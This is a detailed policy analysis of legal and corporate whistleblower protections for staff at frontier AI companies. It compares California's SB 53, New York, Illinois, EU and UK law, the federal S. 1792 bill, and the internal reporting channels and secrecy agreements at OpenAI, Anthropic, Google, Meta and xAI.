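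SB 53 also helps staff outside the safety teams, so "illusion" is too harsh. It created new legal duties, and under section 1102.5 any employee in California may report a breach of them. A company with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It also may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. So an accountant who learns that the company skipped a test its framework had promised can tell the authorities, and section 1102.5 protects her. If the framework promises little, employees have fewer breaches to report.

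Under SB 53, a covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues. From 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of reports from covered employees, which should give the first real evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois protect warnings about danger without setting a minimum number of victims or requiring the employee to work on safety. Under the Illinois standard quoted by LawAI, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". This is as broad as New York's standard, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct.

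In New York, an employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before she goes to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent and serious.

New York's own law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as much like SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. A New York employee who knows that her company is not reporting an incident will then have a violation to report after three days.

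### The European Union and Britain

The EU Directive covers more kinds of people than any of the American laws do, including job applicants, volunteers and suppliers' staff. Since 2 August 2026 it has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, even if they don't tell the company first. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, has an online tool that takes anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. If a company punishes someone who has reported a breach, it has to prove that it had a different reason.

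The Directive also protects some people who go public. It covers those who have reported to the authorities and seen no appropriate action after waiting, usually for three months. It also covers those who have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.

To be protected under the Directive, a person must report a breach of the law rather than just a danger, but for advanced AI the two overlap. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that releases a model despite a serious danger may be breaking the law. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have also promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information. The signatories include OpenAI,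 Anthropic, Google and xAI, while Meta declined. An employee probably can't sue over this promise, because the company made it to the Commission, but the Commission could count retaliation against the company when judging whether it complies with the Act.

Google DeepMind's staff in London must rely on British law, because Britain left the EU before the Directive took effect. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures about danger even if nobody has broken a law, subject to the tests described earlier for what the worker discloses and to whom. An employee can claim unfair dismissal from her first day at work if a protected disclosure was the main reason she lost her job. Compensation has no upper limit, which matters to people with valuable equity. She can also ask the tribunal for interim relief within seven days after the dismissal. If her case looks likely to succeed, the tribunal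 can order the employer to keep paying her until the hearing.

### Bills in Congress

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has passed separate laws for industries such as railways and food, as LawAI explains, but none for AI. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, but only by government employees.

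The main proposal to protect AI whistleblowers is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. An employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could sue the employer in federal court and have a jury hear the case. No contract could waive these rights, and the bill rules out compulsory arbitration. That would override the part of OpenAI's arbitration agreement that sends whistleblowing and retaliation claims to a private arbitrator.

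The federal AI whistleblower bill gives employees six years to file a lawsuit, but the initial complaint to the Labor Department follows the procedure in an aviation law, which allows only 90 days. An employee who missed that first deadline might never reach court, so the six-year limit that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) cites as one of the bill's strengths may be less generous than it sounds.

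The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee, whose chairman received a letter of support from 22 groups, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, took up a matching bill in the House. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress treats it as essential. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but S. 1792 already covered independent contractors when it was introduced.

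In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*). The attempt failed, and Legal 500 listed the bill as still pending on 5 November. The obstacles were evidently not specific to whistleblowing. Republican senators also blocked fast-track attempts for two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Republican senator John Kennedy, who wanted to require a "kill switch" for AI, had said that passing an AI bill before the midterm elections "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

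Congress had not settled the defence bill by 1 December, and the lobbying over it described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) was about chip exports to China. S. 1792 will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. The bill has sponsors in both parties, which should help, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

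The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, could affect whistleblowers less directly. In November Trahan was reworking it, possibly without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would make companies report more safety incidents and submit to audits when they use AI to help build better AI. It would override only less strict state AI laws. An earlier draft by the same pair would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

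A federal law that displaced California's SB 53 might remove both its whistleblower section and the safety duties whose breach any employee may now report. The rewritten version would instead expand what staff may report, because section 1102.5 would cover breaches of each new federal duty.

### A tester's warning about a weapon

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that a new model, with a little coaxing, gives serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. She tells her manager. The company adds a filter that she considers inadequate and releases the model. She writes to the US attorney general, and the company fires her a month later. The company has broken no law, because it followed its published safety framework and did not lie about the risk. LawAI uses a similar case to show that section 1102.5 leaves out warnings about dangers that involve no violation of the law.

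If she works in California, section 1102.5 protects her only if she reasonably believed the release was illegal. SB 53 probably does protect her, because testing for dangerous abilities is risk assessment, biological weapons are on the list of harms, and such a weapon could easily kill more than 50 people. She also chose a permitted recipient, whereas a letter to a state legislator would not have counted.

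Small changes to the facts would remove this protection. SB 53 would probably not apply if the model had helped with conventional explosives, however many people they could kill, because its list of harms does not include them. A product engineer who came across the same test result in a chat channel would not be a covered employee, and neither would an outside evaluator, who is not employed by the company.

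In New York or Illinois, the tester and the product engineer would both have good claims, whatever the type of weapon. The tester has already told her manager, so she has met New York's notice requirement.

The assumption that the company broke no law is hard to defend in the EU. The AI Act requires the company to reduce the risk, and the company may have failed to do so if the filter was inadequate. The tester needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report concerned a breach. She would have a strong case if she used the AI Office's tool instead of writing to Washington.

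A London tester would have a good claim if the company fired her for telling her manager, especially if she had reported that the filter fails now rather than predicted an attack. Reporting outside the company is harder because there is no obvious regulator to tell. The Health and Safety Executive may come closest, since its remit includes some dangers that people's work poses to the public.

S. 1792 would protect the American tester only if she reasonably believed that the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. The company would argue that its filter was an appropriate response. She could fairly reply that it wasn't if her own tests showed that the filter didn't work, but a colleague who had seen only the first result might not be able to.

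If the tester gave her story to a newspaper instead, neither S. 1792 nor any of the state laws in the table would protect her. EU and British law might, if she had met their conditions for going public.

### What critics would change

AIWI published the critique by Gitau and colleagues in July 2026. It supports S. 1792 but recommends several changes. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues, so the two works are not independent.

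The critics are most persuasive about outside evaluators. Researchers at an organisation such as METR may test a model before release under an agreement between their employer and the lab. They could learn that the lab had reported their results selectively, yet the bill covers only people whom a company pays for their work. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The dismissed Sarbanes-Oxley complaints suggest that, without this change, Congress would have to return to the problem later.

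They also object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law contains. They argue that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that any gesture by the company would give it a defence. This somewhat overstates the problem, because the bill also protects an employee who reasonably believes that a failure has occurred, even if she is mistaken. But the words would still lead to arguments about what counts as an appropriate response, and lawyers could not predict the result until courts had decided some cases. Removing them would add little to companies' burden, because the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

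Another problem is that the bill promises double back pay without specifying whether it includes equity the employee has not yet earned, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it equity. If back pay covered only cash, an engineer earning the median who was out of work for a year would receive between about $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what she would have earned anyway. Someone whose shares had risen sharply could lose much more than that. The critics want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

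Many researchers at American labs are foreigners whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer's sponsorship. S. 1792 does not mention immigration, so a worker might win her case years after she had to leave. The critics therefore propose work authorisation and protection from removal while the complaint is pending. They also propose protecting reports about state AI laws and fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue. They would ban contracts that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does for securities violations.

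Their most contentious proposal would protect employees who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. They accept that no American law goes this far, although the EU and Britain already protect such disclosures under certain conditions.

### The trade secret objection

Companies worry that a whistleblower law could protect people who give away valuable secrets. LawAI shares this worry and warns about poached employees, but it says a law can limit protection to reports made to a government office that handles them securely. The government then gets the warning without competitors or criminals seeing it.

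This answers most of the objection to S. 1792, which does not protect disclosures to the press. But the bill protects reports to any member of Congress, and few congressional offices are equipped to guard the details of a dangerous model. Naming a single secure office would be safer, although some employees might trust their own representative more. A warning also rarely needs to include the most valuable secrets. The tester in the example can explain what the model did without handing over its weights.

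The objection is stronger against protecting employees who go public. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from their proposal but not trade secrets. They could address much of the concern by also excluding technical details that would help someone copy the model or repeat the dangerous result.

Trade secret law could also leave the employee unprotected. The existing federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials applies only to suspected violations of law. S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of providing information and does not extend that immunity. If the tester's letter contained a trade secret and the company had broken no law, the company could argue that her disclosure was unlawful and that the bill did not protect her. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of protecting warnings about dangers that break no law, but Congress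 could settle the matter with one sentence.

### Lessons from 30 whistleblowers

These laws are based on the assumption that protection will encourage people to speak. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what motivates and deters whistleblowers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group, and searched news reports, interviews and academic work for details. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Where the record was incomplete, they gave a range.

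Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% had their careers harmed. At least 87% seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons. Half first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. At least 43% had feared retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

The sample has serious limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only well-known people who spoke out, so it can't show what stopped others from speaking. Famous cases may also involve worse retaliation than ordinary ones, since a dramatic dismissal attracts reporters. The figures are more useful for describing what a prominent whistleblower may face than for estimating the risk to an AI researcher who reports a concern.

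Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty that follows from their report, as the SEC does at 10% to 30%. Money seems to have motivated only 27% of their sample, but just four people had used an official process that could have paid them. They cite a review of experiments, which found that rewards make people more likely to report. They suggest a higher share for AI staff, who may be giving up lucrative careers, unless the penalties are very large. The share should stay below 100%, or an employee and a company could profit by breaking the law together and splitting the reward.

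A reward would do little under present AI laws. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and a 30% share of that would be $300,000, much less than the $1.7 million or more in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. The tester in the example would get nothing, because the company broke no law and would pay no penalty. S. 1792 offers no rewards either. Rewards therefore suit violations of clear rules better than warnings about lawful dangers, for which protection from retaliation matters more.

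Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because they chose famous cases, and that stress may have kept some people from considering anonymity. Beri and Baker want AI staff to be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform like the AI Office's. This would help most with facts that many employees know. If only five people have seen a test result, the company can probably guess who reported it.

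Beri and Baker's last concern is staffing. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. They cite estimates that only 30 to 50 employees sift the agency's tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each a year. An office for AI would receive far fewer, but its staff would have to judge technical claims about unreleased models, and people who expect no response may not bother to report. LawAI also recommends a hotline or a designated government office. S. 1792 creates neither, so reports would go to whichever agency or member of Congress the employee chose.

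## How do the companies' own channels for raising concerns work?

Whistleblower laws mostly help people after a company has punished them. A company's own reporting channel could settle a concern much earlier, if staff trust it enough to use it. Two frontier developers have published detailed policies for their channels: OpenAI in October 2024, five months after the row over its exit papers, and Anthropic in December 2025.

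If a tester tells her manager that a safeguard on a new model doesn't work and the manager goes ahead with the release, her options depend on her company and, at OpenAI, also on the year.

### OpenAI's policy in 2024 and 2026

In late 2024 the tester could have used the three-page Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2024) had just published. It let officers, employees and contract workers go to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports at any hour. OpenAI sent alleged misconduct to investigators, and some categories went on to the board's Audit Committee. Complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject. Unless the tester could show that the release broke a law or a company rule, her report would probably have gone to the people who had approved the release.

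AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists this confusing scope and the legal team's control of the process among seven weaknesses of the 2024 text that were likely to deter well-informed staff. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* also objects to the legal team's control, because the lawyers who handled a complaint might later have to defend the company against it.

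The replacement policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January 2026 makes it easier for the tester to raise a concern. It covers anyone who provides services to the company, including interns and agents, but covers former staff only where EU law requires it. It now has a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", such as a breach of the company's safety framework or an inadequate safeguard, so she needs only a reasonable belief that the problem deserves more attention. OpenAI encourages her to argue her case in ordinary meetings first. If that fails, she can go to the Compliance team, which also runs the Integrity Line.

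Compliance then discusses the concern with experts to find out whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. If they did, Compliance can treat the release as a business decision and close the matter. The tester might learn only that senior managers knew the safeguard was broken and released the model anyway. Compliance may instead pass her concern to senior leaders, to the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body whose advice those leaders can override) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It doesn't have to, and the policy gives her no right of appeal.

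A tester would get firmer promises from OpenAI if she could report a safety problem as misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two working days and normally gives an update within 30. In cases such as harassment or retaliation, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. AIWI praises these timelines without mentioning that they appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises only to say when the review has ended. An intentional breach of the company's AI policies counts as misconduct, so a tester who can show that managers knowingly skipped a required test would do better to report it as misconduct.

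The Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions without learning who she is, and OpenAI says it has no access to the metadata that could identify her. The older policy was stronger in one respect, because it prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters and the 2026 text has no such rule.

It is also unclear who would handle a complaint about the head of Compliance or the chief executive. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but doesn't say who else would receive the report if it found one. The company may notify the Audit Committee if the allegations are serious.

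The new policy is much clearer about reporting outside the company. Staff may report to any authority, including Congress and California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. Leaks to the media, however, are among the policy's examples of misconduct, which OpenAI expects colleagues to report. Only the EU appendix describes circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes public. OpenAI (2026) adds in its announcement of the policy that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures.

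### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic's published channel covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will assess and limit the risks of its models. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not made public.

A tester at Anthropic therefore has to judge whether releasing the model broke the RSP. By Anthropic's own account, small lapses can count as breaches. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had left basic techniques out of some tests, as Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to the RSP. Releasing a model despite a serious danger might not count as a breach if the RSP allowed it. Version 3.0, in February 2026, weakened Anthropic's earlier commitments to pause, so staff now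 have fewer firm promises to hold the company to.

Anthropic released a revised reporting policy internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly in March. The revision added more ways to report and lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation, which helps those who aren't sure they have anything to report.

Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks it also covers research partners and outside evaluators. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting platform. Staff can use it from a personal device and after they leave the company. A random password lets them log back in to read and answer messages.

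By default the report goes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, he and the chief executive had the final say on releases, so a complaint that a release broke the RSP could easily be a complaint about his own decision. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder and the chief executive's sister. She also sat on the board, which satisfied the RSP's promise that such complaints would reach a director, but a tester could reasonably doubt her independence.

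Version 2.2 also required the officer to brief the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had to give regular briefings to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. The company did not mention staff reports when it announced this requirement.

### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI its criticisms beforehand, but OpenAI said a revision was already under way. AIWI calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It still faults OpenAI for leaving unclear how independent Compliance is and whether staff could enforce the promise not to retaliate, since most American employees can be fired at any time without a reason. AIWI's article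 on Anthropic offered first impressions rather than a grade.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items and gives a zero where it has no information. It uses companies' survey answers as well as published documents, so a company can score well on a policy that the public can't read. The table shows selected items from the July 2026 edition, with the averages from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) for comparison.

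| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, winter 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way messages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement that NDAs can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
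| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for OpenAI's anonymous reporting system looks like a mistake, because its policy describes one. Full marks would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. But the 10 for a separate channel for complaints about executives seems too generous, since the policy describes no such channel. If that score were also corrected, to zero, OpenAI's average would fall back to 5.4. Small differences between the three leading companies therefore mean little.

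The rise since 2025 is also partly due to publication. Anthropic's score for making its policy accessible went from 0 to 10 once the document was public, though the channel itself may not have changed. Over the same period, its score for protecting people who go to the media fell from 10 to 0. All the companies are still far below a good general standard. In its summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave ISO 37002, the international guideline for whistleblowing systems, 8.35 on its scale, compared with 3.56 for OpenAI and 2.44 for Anthropic.

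### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Google's public code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and the company gave more detail in its survey answers. Meta has published a harassment policy, and its code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that outsiders can't obtain. xAI has said that its staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but it has published no policy.

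Meta told the institute that it was writing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its safety framework. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and every report would eventually reach the company's internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. Reports would therefore at least reach people with the power to act, but the chief AI officer is presumably responsible for many of the decisions staff might complain about, and Meta described no way to bypass that officer.

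Large developers covered by California's SB 53 must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates, but the law doesn't require them to publish their whistleblowing policies. Public pressure to publish has had mixed results. Transformer reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer questions about whether they would publish their policies, and that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish. AIWI declined to name the company.

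### Telling staff that the policy exists

Knowing that the policy exists matters more to staff than its publication. One example of a healthy risk culture in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is telling workers about the whistleblower protection policy every year and making it readily available to them, for instance on the company's website. Google and xAI have signed the code, so this applies to them as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic.

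The code does not make this a strict duty, so a signatory that skipped the yearly reminder would not clearly be in breach, though the European Commission could ask what it had done instead. Putting the policy on an internal site would probably be enough, so Google and xAI could comply without showing it to outsiders. A yearly reminder would still help, because many DeepMind staff had overlooked or forgotten a clause in their own contracts.

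According to AIWI, SB 53 requires companies to notify staff of their rights under the law every year and to report whistleblowing activity to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found neither commitment in OpenAI's policy, although the company may do both in practice.

### What has happened to people who raised concerns

At Google, publicity seems to have quickly achieved what Andreas Kirsch's formal complaint had not. By his account, his objection to DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism in September 2026 led nowhere, but Google began to retreat within two weeks of his publishing the clause. The comparison is rough, because his internal complaint may have helped and Sofia Liguori's BBC interview added to the pressure. In July, Google had scored 9 out of 10 for stating that its agreements can't block safety reports. The statement may well have been sincere, but the clause Kirsch had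 signed contained no exception for them.

Staff at OpenAI have also complained about how the company tests its models. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet its leaders' launch date. Members of the safety team felt pressure to rush, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful. The Integrity Line had opened that April, but under the policy published later that year, a complaint about a rushed launch would have counted as one about a business decision.

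The case of Ryan Beiermeister is harder to judge. OpenAI dismissed her from her job as a safety executive in January 2026, after she had opposed a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted the dismissal against OpenAI, although the dispute is unresolved. OpenAI's new policy, also published in January 2026, forbids retaliation, but its definition of retaliation leaves out "honest feedback or performance management". A company can usually describe a dismissal in those terms, so the ban protects staff only if someone independent decides whether the description is fair.

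Meta has taken a harder line with Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of global public policy, who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. At a public event in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever Facebook came up.

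Some internal reports do lead to action. A senior Google sales employee in Britain reported a manager who had boasted to clients about his sex life and shown them a nude photograph of his wife. Google dismissed him for gross misconduct. She later claimed that her own redundancy was retaliation, but an employment judge rejected all her claims. Complaints like hers are easier to resolve than the tester's, because stopping the manager's behaviour did not threaten a product launch.

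These cases became public because something went wrong or somebody sued, so they can't show how the channels usually perform. The institute found no public reports of retaliation at Anthropic, which could mean that the channel works or that nobody has tested it on a question the company cared about. Figures on use and outcomes would help, but no frontier AI developer publishes them regularly, whereas Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. Anthropic has gone furthest among the AI developers, giving METR some informal information about how staff had used its channel and promising to monitor and review whether it complies with its reporting policy.

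### Reporting inside first

The risk of retaliation matters to anyone deciding whether to use a company channel. According to AIWI's article on Anthropic's policy, in 2021, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had reported internally first, and 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had done the same.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's annual report to Congress on its whistleblower programme for the 2021 financial year. It covers only insiders who won an award, and it includes people who had told nobody but understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew, so it doesn't measure how many worried employees speak up internally.

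The origin of the 95% figure is less clear. AIWI attributed it to the SEC, then a month later cited research by Kohn and colleagues for a similar figure, over 90%, for corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws in general. Stephen Kohn is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and has long worked with the National Whistleblower Center, which generally advises insiders to avoid company channels. It is safer to treat the number as an estimate from advocates than as an official statistic.

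One figure counts award winners and the other counts retaliation cases. If they described the same people, the odds of retaliation would be about six times as high for those who reported internally first (95 to 5, against 75 to 25). Part of the gap is inevitable, because an employer can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The figures are good evidence that reporting internally exposes people to retaliation, but they don't show how likely it is.

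The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's protections against retaliation, which include double back pay, cover only people who have reported to the SEC. Staff who use only the company's channel have to rely on other laws, which adds to their risk. AIWI advises seeing an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious.

AI staff often have less choice about where to raise a concern than an accountant who discovers fraud. Many of the dangers they worry about involve no breach of securities law, and their colleagues may be the only people who can understand a faulty safeguard or fix it before release.

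## What would make a researcher's consent to secrecy informed?

The reporting channels that AI companies run mostly send warnings to the company itself. On 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Vox published OpenAI's exit terms, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to warn other people too. They argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that insiders are among the few people who can hold these companies to account until governments supervise them effectively, but that broad confidentiality agreements let insiders raise concerns only with the companies that may be at fault. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there.

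### The "Right to Warn" letter

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. The table compares them with what each company has said or done in public since.

| Principle | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risk, and no threat to vested equity because of it | Mostly | Mostly | For new hires, after they leave | No public commitment |
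| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly: anonymous reports go to an executive | Partly: anonymous reports go to the Compliance team | Full policy not public | Full policies not public |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public and outside experts, if trade secrets stay protected | Partly | Partly: reports to authorities only | Partly | xAI: imminent threats, to government agencies |
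| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other routes fail | No | Only where EU law requires it | Apparently, in an unpublished policy | No |

Companies have relaxed their limits on criticism by staff more than their other secrecy terms, after the press embarrassed them over those limits. Meta is the main exception. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the US National Labor Relations Board ruled some of Meta's broad non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal, and that Meta still enforces an agreement against the author of a critical memoir.

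Nobody has fully met the request for a "verifiably" anonymous route, which would let staff check that the company can't identify them. OpenAI says it has no access to identifying metadata, but its staff have to take that on trust. None of the published policies offers a route to an independent expert organisation either.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows why that gap matters. The company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, and a spokesperson quoted in Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* said they had broken "the trust essential to our work". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence of the risks of self-policing. The letter would have protected such conversations only if they left out trade secrets. OpenAI hasn't said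 what the researchers shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the principle would have covered them.

The request to protect people who publish confidential information is the most radical, but Hilton and colleagues accept that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it before going public. A company that set up such a process would therefore give its staff much less reason to talk to the press. OpenAI protects disclosures only as far as the law requires. It still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures, and gives national security as a reason.

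### Better agreements

Companies could achieve much of the letter's purpose by rewriting the agreements. Hilton and colleagues wrote little about how staff come to sign them.

An applicant can read every page of a job contract and still not know that the company will ask her to sign a ban on criticism on her last day. The company could attach the exit agreement to the offer letter and promise not to ask for more later. She would then see the terms while she still had other offers, and a rival lab with better terms could point that out. This wouldn't help people who don't read the attachment, and even a careful reader can't know what she will want to say in three years.

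If the non-disparagement clause is removed, a researcher no longer has to predict her future opinions to give informed consent. A promise not to enforce the clause is much weaker, as Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out about Google's assurance to its existing staff. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, had such a promise when he spoke to TIME, but he still thought the interview might cost him access to equity worth millions of dollars.

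A company that drops its non-disparagement clause can still sue over damaging lies. If it wants a clause anyway, it could limit it to statements that an employee knows to be false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. A former general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board suggested this limit, according to the law firm Jenner & Block, though her opinion did not have the force of law.

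Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo told TIME that broad confidentiality terms would make speaking out risky even without a ban on criticism. A short list of what must stay secret would help more than the usual clause covering "all non-public information", because the signer could check a planned remark against it. Some remarks would still be hard to classify, and the company would have to update the list as its work changed.

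Ending the duty of secrecy after a set time lets people speak about matters that no longer have commercial value. Anthropic's contractors already have a five-year limit. But American courts have sometimes held that a company lost its rights in a secret when the agreement protecting it expired, so labs are unlikely to put an end date on secrecy about their model weights. A time limit also does little for warnings, because permission to disclose a present danger in five years would come too late to help much.

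Many staff don't know what they may report. One AI employee quoted in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) knew of no government channel and believed that using one "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". A plain carve-out at the top of the agreement would correct that mistake, but it wouldn't remove the fear of retaliation. Gitau and colleagues would go further and forbid any clause that "could reasonably be understood to prohibit or restrict" a protected report. Vague drafting, which now mostly benefits the company, would then count against it.

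The law gives some departing employees time to consider an agreement, and British law requires independent advice before most settlements, but neither rule covers new hires. Companies could give new hires a week to consider the agreement and two hours with a lawyer of their choice. At $600 an hour, the lawyer would cost $1,200, or about 0.2% of the median annual pay reported for an Anthropic engineer. The company should pay a fixed fee and never see the advice. A lawyer could explain which clauses are void and which are worth negotiating, but often couldn't predict how a court would treat an interview about an unpublished test.

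A short quiz would check whether the researcher had understood the advice. Evidence from medical trials suggests that quizzes sometimes improve understanding when wrong answers are corrected, and that clearer forms may help more than shorter ones. A useful quiz would cover specific cases, such as whether a researcher may tell a regulator about a failed test without asking a manager, or tell a journalist that they think the company's published safety report is weak. The company would have to write an answer key, and if its lawyers couldn't agree on the answers, it would need to redraft the agreement before anyone signed it. But a new hire who understands the agreement perfectly and objects to one of its terms still has to sign or lose the job.

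All these measures apply on the first day, when nobody can describe the secrets or dangers that will matter later. A company could therefore ask staff to consent again when they join a restricted project or when tests reveal a serious new risk. It would describe the risk in general terms, remind them what they may report and let them decline the assignment without penalty. Staff who declined would still have to keep the secrets they already knew. The measure would also fail if the company did not admit the new risk, which is when staff most need to speak.

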